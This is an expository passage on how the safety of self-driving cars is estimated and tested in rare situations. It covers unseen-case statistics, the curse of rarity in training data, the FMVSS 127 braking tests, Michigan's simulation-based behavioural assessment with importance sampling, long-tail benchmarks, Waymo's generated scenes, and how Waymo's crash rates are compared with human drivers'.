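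Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same fraction as a test of whether software is ready for release. They argue that it errs on the cautious side, which is true only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true figure in just 53% of runs. A company with a single log therefore shouldn't treat the estimate as an upper limit. The log also has to record every encounter. Engineers often keep a list with one entry per problem, which makes every problem look as if it occurred only once.

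Deciding what counts as a kind is harder. The unseen share is zero if the fleet logs every object as "obstacle", but almost every tree counts as a new kind if it logs all 1,458 tree cases separately. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt split the same recordings into 44 states, and adding movement intensity gave 78. Under a still finer definition, about 95% of expected use fell into states with fewer than five examples each.

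The Good–Turing figure depends partly on how finely someone sorted the log into categories. For braking, useful categories would separate two cases only when the system might handle one correctly and the other wrongly, and engineers often learn which cases to separate after a failure. The figure also doesn't measure how often the car will mishandle new things, because a car with good general obstacle detection could meet new objects every week and stop for all of them.

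### Ordinary things in new combinations

For *WOD-E2E*, Waymo's attempt at a catalogue of long-tail scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs. Rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, which left around 0.03% of the driving. The scenes fall into eleven categories. Most cover everyday matters such as intersections, cyclists and construction zones. The rest include "Others", a category of hand-picked scenes, and one for debris, including animals and furniture.

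Even this search can easily miss very rare situations. If fallen trees appear once per 10 million miles, there is roughly an even chance that the 6.39 million miles contain none. The search rules also rely on labels that Waymo's software attaches to objects automatically, so they may well miss objects the software failed to notice, which are the kind the company would most like to find.

The list also varies from car to car, because Koopman counts a situation as an edge case if the training data doesn't cover it. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had learned from data without rain or construction zones. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) applies much the same test to its dataset. It classes night driving as long-tail because 88% of the scenes are in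 daylight, although every road is dark for much of the year.

Gaps can lie between familiar conditions as well as beyond them. Koopman gives the example of a damp road after rain. A system that has learned from dry and wet roads may treat it as one or the other, even though the right speed is somewhere in between.

The number of situations grows faster than the number of objects, because the same object can require different responses in different contexts. The earlier example was a stop sign on a fixed post or in a worker's hand, and there are more examples near a school. A crossing guard's paddle means stay stopped only when it is raised, and the stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is folded out. A pupil may also wear a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, which the system should ignore. A system that detects the sign perfectly in all of these cases can still brake wrongly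 in several of them, and general obstacle detection doesn't help, because nothing is blocking the road.

A familiar situation can also become a new one when it happens on a large scale. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop. But when a blackout took out signals in San Francisco in December 2025, some of the cars stood still for too long. The Drive reported that the company blamed the scale of the outage. One passenger who gave up and walked thought the number of people crossing had confused the car. Any engineer would list dead signals and pedestrians, but probably no one had listed a whole district of dead signals with crowds crossing at each.

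### Fixing problems one at a time

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has argued that fixing problems as they come up can't eliminate a long series of increasingly rare ones. His first example is a fire insurer that prevents each kind of fire once it has happened. The insurer deals with yearly fires within a few years and once-a-decade fires within a few decades, but the very rare fires that could bankrupt it remain. With cars, the difficulty is the number of rare failures more than the size of any one of them. Once engineers have fixed the easy problems, many of those left come from interactions between several parts of the system. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause trouble, Wentworth counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem could arise. Millions of hours of work would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

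The count is too high. It treats the same six subsystems in a different order as a new combination, and it lets one subsystem fill several of the six places. The number of distinct sets of six is

100! / (6! × 94!) ≈ 1.19 billion

This is about 840 times smaller than a trillion, but checking every set at one per second would still take 38 years.

A more serious objection is that a system can have many possible failures and still be unlikely to fail. Suppose each of the 1.19 billion sets caused a failure once in 10¹⁸ miles. Together they would cause one failure every 840 million miles, which is rarer than deaths among human drivers, at one per 92 million. If each caused a failure once in 10¹⁵ miles, there would be one every 840,000 miles, and the car would be unfit for release. The overall failure rate depends on the probability of each failure as well as the number of sets, and Wentworth's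 argument includes no estimate of those probabilities.

Critics also doubt that real failures involve six subsystems going wrong together. A mediocre self-driving car is more likely to make one simple error, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. A defender of Wentworth can reply that such a car isn't yet good enough for the long tail of rare situations to be its main problem, and that people get by with backup rules like "don't hit things", which work even when they can't tell what the thing is. That seems right, but it partly concedes the critics' point, because engineers can also build a backup rule that covers a million combinations, instead of writing a patch for each.

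Large technology companies release buggy programs, fix the faults that users report, and succeed. Their programs stay full of bugs, but the companies can tolerate this because the bugs rarely kill anyone. A car company doesn't have to handle every rare situation either. It has to get the total failure rate low enough, which is much easier if the tail of rare situations is light or if each fix covers many cases. Wentworth's argument is strongest against a company that can only patch individual faults and has no general rule for situations the patches don't cover.

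### Why rare cases are slow to learn

A fix also has to change how the system behaves. Most current systems learn from examples, and a rare case in the training data can have little effect on what they learn.

Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They thought people used the term "long tail" loosely, and argued that the shape of the distribution isn't essential to the problem. Dangerous events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contains almost no information about them. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

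After each batch of examples, the software training a neural network adjusts the network's weights in the direction that would have reduced its errors. If the ordinary examples contribute nothing to this direction on average, they only add noise. Liu and Feng proved that leaving them in in this case multiplies the variance of the estimated direction by at least 1/p, where p is the share of examples that are safety-critical. With one critical example in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential in rarity, but they define rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/p. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples affect the weights about equally strongly, which is roughly true early in training.

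Liu and Feng warned that rare events are hard to define and identify. The usual methods for rebalancing data at the time could handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, but the imbalance in driving often exceeds a million to one. Liu and Feng suggested collecting or generating more rare events, building models that can reason from general knowledge, and making dangerous events less frequent, for example with roadside sensors.

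In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask how much data a rare case needs. Both work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In their simplified setting, 90% of examples are of one common type with two equally good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, and either answer is equally likely to be recorded. The other 10% are spread across many rare cases, each with one right answer.

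Take a rare case with probability p. In T training examples it turns up about pT times, and each time it moves the weights the right way, so the useful signal grows as pT. The common examples move the weights too. Even when the network has already learned that both answers are equally good, each recorded answer nudges it one way or the other. These nudges add up like a random walk, which strays about √T from its starting point after T steps. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of that lies in the direction that matters for the rare case. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and the signal-to-noise ratio is

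pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the case reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, so T has to be at least about 1/(dp²). A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data. Encountering the case once takes about 1/p examples, so cases rarer than one in d need more data to learn than to encounter once. With d = 1,000, a one-in-a-million case appears after about a million examples, but the network needs about a billion to learn it.

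The last step extends this to the whole tail. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the probability of the rth most common rare case is proportional to r^(−β), a pattern known as Zipf's law. A smaller β means a heavier tail. The network learns the commoner cases first, and its remaining error ε is the total probability of the cases it hasn't learned. After it has learned the first i cases, ε is proportional to i^(1−β), while the next case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). Putting that probability into the 1/p² requirement gives

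ε ∝ T^(−(β − 1)/(2β))

Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β = 2, where the exponent is 1/4, and 1,024 times as much when β = 1.25, where it is 1/10. Noise from the common examples is only part of the reason. Even if the network only needed a fixed number of examples of each case, halving the error would take 4 times as much data with β = 2 and 32 times as much with β = 1.25.

These values of β are illustrative. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't measure β for driving. They put the exponents for large language models below 0.1, and a β of 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1. Their analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, and they conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks do even worse.

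More importantly, it also assumes that the network sees each case in training only as often as the case occurs. If engineers show the network a rare case 1,000 times as often, the required number of training examples can fall by a factor of up to a million. They have to find the case first, and repeating one recording of a tree can't replace recordings of many different trees. But companies already reweight their data in this way, and there is some evidence that it works. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random. So the formula is a good argument against relying on more ordinary miles, but it doesn't set a limit on what a learned system can do. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells driving systems and offers its own tool as a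 solution.

### Whether software can list the tail

The tool is called Meteor. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, introduce it with the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing the traffic. If this scene has probability p, a system that gets it wrong every time adds only about p to its average error. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it puts almost no pressure on the system to improve here. They propose a different objective, "scenario boosting":

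min over θ, max over s, of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's weights, s is a scenario described in words, and G(s) is a source of many variations on that scenario. The function ℓ measures the error when the network f_θ receives the input x and the right answer is y. Training concentrates on the scenario with the worst average error, however rare it is. Averaging within each scenario guards against bad data, because a search for the single worst example would often find a mislabelled image.

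Meteor is an AI agent that works with both images and text. It searches an index of millions of hours of driving for situations that the perception system handles badly. It starts from a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, the system seems to need a visible head, torso and legs before it will rank something highly as a person. Meteor then writes search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", collects the matching scenes, and checks whether the system does significantly worse on them than on average. If it does, the scenes are added to the training data. Where there is too little real footage, a generative model produces synthetic footage.

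Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the long tail of rare driving situations huge but "enumerable". Koopman thinks that edge cases are infinite for practical purposes, and that companies have learned, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that they can't catch them all. He thinks the useful goal is to catch enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, which he expects to take at least another decade, if it is possible at all. He also doubts that retraining always fixes a known problem, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses.

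There is fairly good evidence that developers can fix a system's weaknesses one named class of situation at a time. In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 4,244 roadworks scenes from dashcam videos in 17 US cities. They first tested planners, which choose the car's path, by giving them the positions of surrounding objects directly. The best purely learned planner, which had trained on ordinary fleet data, scored 32.7 out of 100, compared with 53.0 for a rule-based planner and 57.5 for a learned planner with a rule-based safety check. They then gave a separate camera-based planner extra training on roadworks, and its sideways error fell by 65%. *OpenLongTail* (2026) also reports gains in simulated driving after training on rare scenes converted from other video, though the benefit depended on how closely the added scenes matched the test scenes.

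Both results concern classes that somebody had already chosen. The claim that software can find all the classes goes much further, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua publish no measurements of how much Meteor has found or how far it has improved any system. Its search begins with failures on recorded data, so a kind of failure generally has to occur at least once in that data before Meteor can name it. At 30 mph, a million hours of footage covers 30 million miles, which would include about three fallen trees. That may be enough to prompt a search and generate more examples. A million hours almost certainly isn't enough for something a car meets once in 100 billion miles, unless it belongs to a family that Meteor has already named.

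Mobileye and Koopman disagree partly because they count different things. Mobileye counts classes, such as partly hidden pedestrians, while Koopman counts contexts, such as who is holding the stop sign and how. Even if a list included "hand-held stop sign", the car could still have to work out what each one means.

Mobileye could test its claim with the Good–Turing formula. If rare situations can be listed at the level of Meteor's classes, the share of failures whose class appears only once should fall towards zero as the footage grows. If that share stays high, Koopman is closer to the truth, and the car will need a reliable way to detect situations nobody listed. He called for this in 2018 and in 2026 still considers it far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

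## Specified tests and simulation

A company can lay a fallen tree across a test track, or model one in a simulator, and send the car towards it as often as it likes. A hundred cars would need about 137 years on the road to have the 299 encounters with fallen trees, but on a track those encounters take about 50 hours, at ten minutes a run. But somebody has to choose the tree, the light and the speed beforehand, and the result holds only for trees much like that one.

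### The US emergency braking standard

The main US test of this kind is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024. It covers automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the requirements. A car must avoid any collision with a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. At up to 90 mph the brakes must still come on automatically, but the car doesn't have to stop in time. (At 0.7 g, braking alone takes about 183 feet from 62 mph and 386 feet from 90 mph.) For pedestrians, the brakes must come on at up to 45 mph, and the system must detect people in daylight and darkness.

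The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a supplier of test equipment, lists only a few situations. Either the vehicle ahead is stopped, slowing down or moving slowly, or a pedestrian dummy crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. To pass under NHTSA's final rule, the vehicle being tested must avoid contact.

Two further tests check for unneeded braking. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover unsafe pavement. Steel reflects radar strongly, so a badly tuned system may mistake the plate for a car. In the other, the car passes between two stationary vehicles outside its path. In both tests, the standard limits how much deceleration the system may add.

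FMVSS 127 doesn't set a failure rate. If a laboratory runs one situation five times and the car stops every time, the zero-failure formula shows at 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 45% of such runs. Ten runs without a failure lower that bound to 26%. Passing both false-activation tests is even weaker evidence that the car meets a target such as one false stop per 100,000 miles.

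That calculation slightly understates the value of track tests. A track removes most of the variation that makes a car fail on some days and not others, so a car that stops five times for the same dummy on the same dry tarmac will very probably stop a sixth time, and probably from lower speeds too. A handful of runs is therefore decent evidence that the car can stop for that target.

Passing a specified test is poor evidence of how a system handles situations outside that test. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines the lead vehicle as a test device in the same lane that faces the same way as the car under test. A car standing sideways across the lane and a tree both fall outside that definition.

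The fixed tests are hard enough to expose weaknesses in current systems. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* mentions preliminary tests of 2025 models, which suggest that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Almost every new car already has some form of emergency braking, so the dispute is over how well it has to work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have now kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

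Carmakers petitioned against the standard in 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out the minor changes NHTSA made in response that November, such as correcting an error in one pedestrian test. An industry group then went to court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title of its press release, the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that finds the delay "particularly confounding" because the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also depend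 on automatic braking.

### How safety standards treat unknown situations

Three other standards deal with situations that nobody has written a test for. They mostly describe how a company should look for such situations and argue that it has looked hard enough.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the camera works as designed but the software mistakes a tree trunk for a shadow. The standard sorts situations by whether the company knows about them and whether they are hazardous. If a company knows that its car misses trunks at dusk, it has to fix the problem or keep the car off the road at dusk. Crowds crossing at dead traffic signals all over San Francisco were probably an unknown hazardous situation until the blackout of December 2025. A company looks for such situations through road driving, randomised simulation and analysis until it can argue that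 the remaining risk is acceptable. The company sets its own acceptance criterion, so it still has to decide how many miles are enough.

ISO 34502 describes how to build test scenarios under the same approach. It covers only reasonably foreseeable events that a competent, careful driver could keep from becoming a crash. Engineers list possible disturbances in the car's perception, the surrounding traffic and the car's control, then combine them. This can produce combinations nobody had pictured, such as low sun with a sudden cut-in on a wet road, but it cannot produce a disturbance that is missing from the list.

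UL 4600 covers the safety case, the argument that the whole vehicle is safe. Koopman led its drafting, and it fits his view that companies won't catch every edge case. It lists many things to consider but sets no pass marks for driving. It also requires a company to monitor its cars after release for signs that the argument was wrong, so that unexpected events on the road lead to corrections.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that these standards examine the vehicle's functions and components instead of how it behaves among other road users. They want an outside body to test behaviour directly, without access to the car's internals. NHTSA may move in a similar direction. A rulemaking on its agenda would seek comment on how to assess automated driving systems, and the agency expects to develop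 repeatable tests of particular driving skills.

### A driving test for software

The Michigan-led group includes Liu and Feng, who described the curse of rarity. Its assessment has two parts, and the first, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a human driving test. The group tried it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, published in October).

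The test covers 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each and 783 in all. The researchers graded the cases by how hard the car would have to brake. For vehicles cutting in, they took 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic and looked at how hard human drivers had braked. A case counts as high-risk if it requires braking as hard as the hardest-braking 1% of those drivers. The researchers left out cases that need almost no response and cases beyond anything the human drivers had managed. The car attempted each case three times, and a single collision meant it failed the skill.

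Autoware passed six of the 14. The table shows seven of them.

| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across the car's path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
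| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

The two pedestrian rows are the most striking. The car never hit anyone at a crosswalk, and it hit most of the people who crossed elsewhere. Poor eyesight can't explain this, because Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave the system the true positions of everything around it. The fault lay in prediction, decision or control. (The cases in the two rows may also differ in difficulty.)

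Bypassing perception also limits what the traffic-light results can show. The car made the right decision in all 120 runs, but the test didn't check whether it could read a lamp against low sun or tell which lamp governed its lane. The cases differed only in how many seconds the car was from the stop line. If the runs are treated as independent trials, 120 without a failure put an upper bound of about 2.5% on the failure rate, 25,000 times the illustrative target of one failure in a million.

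Liu and colleagues do attach a 95% confidence level to a pass, but its meaning is different because it depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will also pass similar cases. They add cases until the areas around the passed cases cover enough of the range. In their worked example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is reasonable if the car's behaviour changes smoothly with speed and distance, but it doesn't always. In the second part of their assessment, they found a fault that appeared only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to the car.

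The group also ran ten physical tests on a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which had to use its own cameras. A robot platform moved a dummy car across the Tesla's path in five runs and a dummy child in the other five, with the Tesla travelling at about 20 mph. The Tesla passed all ten. These passes are informative because Autoware had done badly at both skills in simulation, but five passes at each skill still leave the 45% upper bound on the failure rate.

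Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing shouldn't concentrate on rare events. The finding is a good reason to test ordinary skills, but it doesn't show that cars handle rare events well. If rare situations made up one in 100,000 of all situations and caused 5% of crashes, such a situation would be, on average, more than 5,000 times as likely to lead to a crash as an ordinary one.

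### Importance sampling

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, sends the car on whole laps of the simulated town and estimates how often it crashes. Plain simulation would be slow, because realistic simulated drivers rarely cause trouble. The group uses importance sampling, a statistical technique that makes rare events common and then corrects for having done so.

Suppose a car crashes once in a million simulated trips. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, the tester needs about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million trips. (The 10% here is one standard error. It corresponds to the 20% margin at 95% confidence in the RAND table, which took 96 failures.) Now suppose the tester makes the other drivers more reckless, so that the same crash happens once in a hundred trips. Ten thousand trips then produce about 100 crashes. The tester made each crash 10,000 times as likely,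 so each counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is

100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is the right answer from a ten-thousandth of the trips. In general, the estimated crash rate over n trips is

(1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where C(xᵢ) is 1 if trip xᵢ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the probability of that trip in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic.

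The saving is this large only in the ideal case, where the tester has made every kind of crash more likely by the same factor. Suppose half of the real risk comes from debris in the lane, and the tester has changed only the other drivers' behavior. Debris then causes a crash once in two million trips, so the chance of seeing a debris crash in 10,000 trips is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the tester will report about half of the true crash rate, with an apparent error margin of 10%. When a debris crash does occur, it counts at full weight and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The method is still unbiased, since the estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost any single test will give a misleading estimate.

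The choice of which situations to make more common in the simulator therefore matters a great deal. At each moment, Liu and colleagues' software scores the possible moves of every nearby vehicle. The score is the probability that a human driver would make the move, multiplied by the probability that the move would lead to a crash. The software picks the most threatening vehicle and makes its dangerous moves more likely, while the others drive normally.

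The second probability comes from a model of human driving that stands in for the car under test. The simulator therefore produces more of the situations that are dangerous for human drivers. If the car has a weakness that human drivers don't share, the simulator won't test it more often. It also changes only how other vehicles drive, so it would never make fallen trees more common.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in 936 hours of computer time. Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of 3 per million miles for drivers in Michigan. At one small roundabout, the car planned a new path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the group reported it. The car also stopped unnecessarily in the middle of a left turn on a green light, a fault nobody had written a test for. Its prediction software took no account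 of traffic lights, so it predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would drive straight through a red one.

At the measured rate of three crashes per 1,000 miles, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling was hardly necessary for this demonstration. For a car as good as a human driver, plain simulation would need about 33 million miles to produce as many. Importance sampling would be useful there, but missing a kind of crash would also distort the result most there.

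The group published its best-known version of the technique in *Nature* in 2023, with Feng as lead author. It trained the simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from trial and reward. This training normally fails because of the curse of rarity, so Feng and colleagues deleted the uneventful moments from the records and joined up the critical ones. They called this method dense reinforcement learning, and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating normal traffic. They also ran it on a test track, with a real car responding to virtual vehicles. The 2026 assessment extends this work into a complete test for outside examiners. Some developers now use simulators that generate the scene itself.

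### Benchmarks of rare scenes

Researchers usually compare driving software on shared collections of recorded scenes. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger collections, with 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from cars run by the company Motional. A language model scored recordings for difficulty, and people then confirmed about 82% of its picks. A scene qualifies only if something unusual made the car act differently, such as by braking or changing lanes, so a man in a dinosaur costume standing on the pavement wouldn't count if the car drove on as normal.

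The benchmark tests a system's planned paths and its answers to more than 16,000 questions, including whether a different action would have been safe. Huang and colleagues found that training on written explanations improved a system's planning, even when it produced no text while driving. The answers about alternative actions are judgements, because nobody carried out those actions. Reviewers agreed with the model's first draft of these answers 76% of the time, and they corrected the rest or dropped clips they couldn't settle.

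Choosing which recordings to test on is error-prone. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rank traffic recordings by danger in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*. Its score of 0.792 on one dataset means that, given one hazardous scene and one harmless scene, it ranks the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time. This is useful for narrowing down a huge archive, but a company that kept only the top-ranked recordings would lose some hazardous scenes.

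Waymo's catalogue of long-tail scenes, *WOD-E2E*, also serves as a benchmark. The software receives a scene up to a critical moment and must plan a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have scored several possible paths out of 10, and the software's score depends on how close its path comes to the ones they rated highly. Good systems now score about 8.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tested what such a score means. In 151 of Waymo's scenes, they compared each planned path with the expert driver's and checked whether the difference introduced a new threat. Their method, FluidTest, sorts threats into 32 kinds. Poutine, a planner built on a model that handles images and language, added at least one threat in 65% of its paths, and RAP, a more conventional planner, did so in 51%. Poutine did worse even though its paths were on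 average closer to the expert's (2.44 metres away, against 2.62 for RAP). Among the paths with the highest rater scores, 40% still added a threat.

FluidTest's rates include anything a cautious driver might object to, even merely poor driving, so they aren't crash rates. Only 17% of Poutine's paths and 9% of RAP's raised a collision threat. The labels also depend on who assigns them. The three researchers on the project agreed on 79% of scenes, and outside annotators were less consistent. But the main finding doesn't depend on exact labels. An average over many scenes can look good even when one path is a metre off in the wrong direction and leads into a parked truck.

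In all of these benchmarks, the software proposes a path but no car follows it. In a closed-loop simulator, the car's actions change what happens next, so late braking affects the outcome. *OpenLongTail* includes a test of this kind, with cyclists, work zones, unusual vehicles and complicated junctions. Before extra training, one driving model collided in 58.8% of scenes. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen drives cut this to 11.1%, and adding rare scenes cut it to zero, whether the added footage was real or partly generated. The rate was 5.6% in two versions that used scenes from Waymo's dataset.

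Those percentages fit a test of about 18 scenes, in which 11.1% is two collisions and 5.6% is one. A system with no collisions in 18 scenes could still have a collision rate of up to about 15%. The large gain came from ordinary driving data, and the measured contribution of the rare scenes depends on two collisions.

### Scenes that never happened

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a vehicle ahead driving into tree branches.

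Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change what Waymo's own car does, for example to check whether it could safely have kept going instead of giving way. They can rearrange the roads, signals and other road users. Or they can ask in words for what they want, such as snow or nightfall. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because it starts from real footage.

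Contrary to the usual objection, a simulator can produce situations that its makers didn't think of and its data didn't contain, because it can combine known features in new ways. If engineers list 20 features of a scene with three settings each, they have thought of only 60 settings, but the simulator can combine them in about 3.5 billion ways. The Michigan group hadn't thought of Autoware's roundabout fault, but found it by letting ordinary vehicles meet in enough different positions. A model that has learned from a huge range of videos has far more features to combine than one company's driving logs can supply.

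The objection is stronger when it concerns the objects and events that make up a scenario. Michigan's simulated traffic could run forever without producing a tree across the road. The World Model can probably generate one, but only if the idea comes from an engineer, a video or an automated search. Mobileye's generated scenarios have the same limit, since the search for them starts from failures in recorded driving. Simulation is therefore better for discovering how a car reacts to known hazards than for discovering new hazards.

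Invented scenes, such as a car meeting an elephant or a half-fallen tree with wires in it, also have no known frequency. Importance sampling needs the real-world probability of each trip to weight the result. If a company generates 10,000 fallen trees and its car fails on 200 of them, the company has shown that the car has a fault. The 2% is an estimate of the failure rate on real roads only if the mix of generated trees resembles the mix of real ones.

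### How well simulation matches the road

In the best published comparison, the Michigan simulator, with only human-like drivers, produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of real Michigan data. The mix of crash types was also close to that recorded in Ann Arbor.

Most of that agreement comes from tuning. Liu and colleagues simulate drivers who sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle, then adjust the rates of such errors and rerun the simulation until the crashes match the statistics. Matching the total after tuning is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that the simulator would predict a number it wasn't tuned to. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulator's traffic density, speed and waiting times at lights.

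Their track test gives some independent support. They put Autoware in a real Lincoln, which drove around the real Mcity among virtual vehicles and had crashes like those in the simulation. In one crash, it braked too late for a virtual car running a red light. This suggests that simulating the car's own motion hadn't distorted the results much. But the other drivers were still virtual, and the software again received the true positions of objects instead of detecting them.

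Other traffic is hard to simulate realistically. Sun and colleagues note that many closed-loop simulators replay recorded traffic or use simple driver models, which can amount to assuming that everyone else will yield. A car that accelerates when it should give way may then avoid a collision in simulation that would have happened on a real street.

Zeng and Dong (2026), in their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, describe generated simulations that drift away from reality or invent things as they run longer. They also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. For braking, small physical details can matter more than how the scene looks. A generated branch may look real on camera but reflect more of the lidar's laser light than a real branch would, so a car that stops for it in simulation might hit a real one.

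A convincing check would use events that happened after the simulator was finished. A company could take the next thousand objects its cars meet in the road, recreate each encounter in the simulator, and compare when the simulated car brakes with when the real one did. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by the time it announced the World Model, so it should have plenty of events to use. The announcement gives no figures on how closely the simulated drives match the real ones.

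## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A fleet that already carries passengers meets whatever is on the road, so nobody has to choose the test situations. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Based on the rates on Waymo's safety page, they had about 182 crashes with a reported injury. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance in the same places, so its cars had 82% fewer.

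Unlike the count of 182 crashes, the 1,023 figure is an estimate, and most of the dispute over Waymo's record is about how to make that estimate.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates human crash rates from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its driverless cars have driven little. Crash rates are higher in dense districts, so it weights the human data for each small area by how much its cars drive there.

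Waymo also adjusts for crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls to about 696 and Waymo's advantage to 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

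The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because Waymo's figures include every crash that one of its cars is in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Dividing the number of US crashes by the number of miles driven therefore gives a human rate that is only a little over half the correct one.

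The count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. This counts as a Waymo crash, although the car had handled its braking situation correctly.

On the other hand, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The 182 crashes don't include this one, although the Waymo's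 stop contributed to it.

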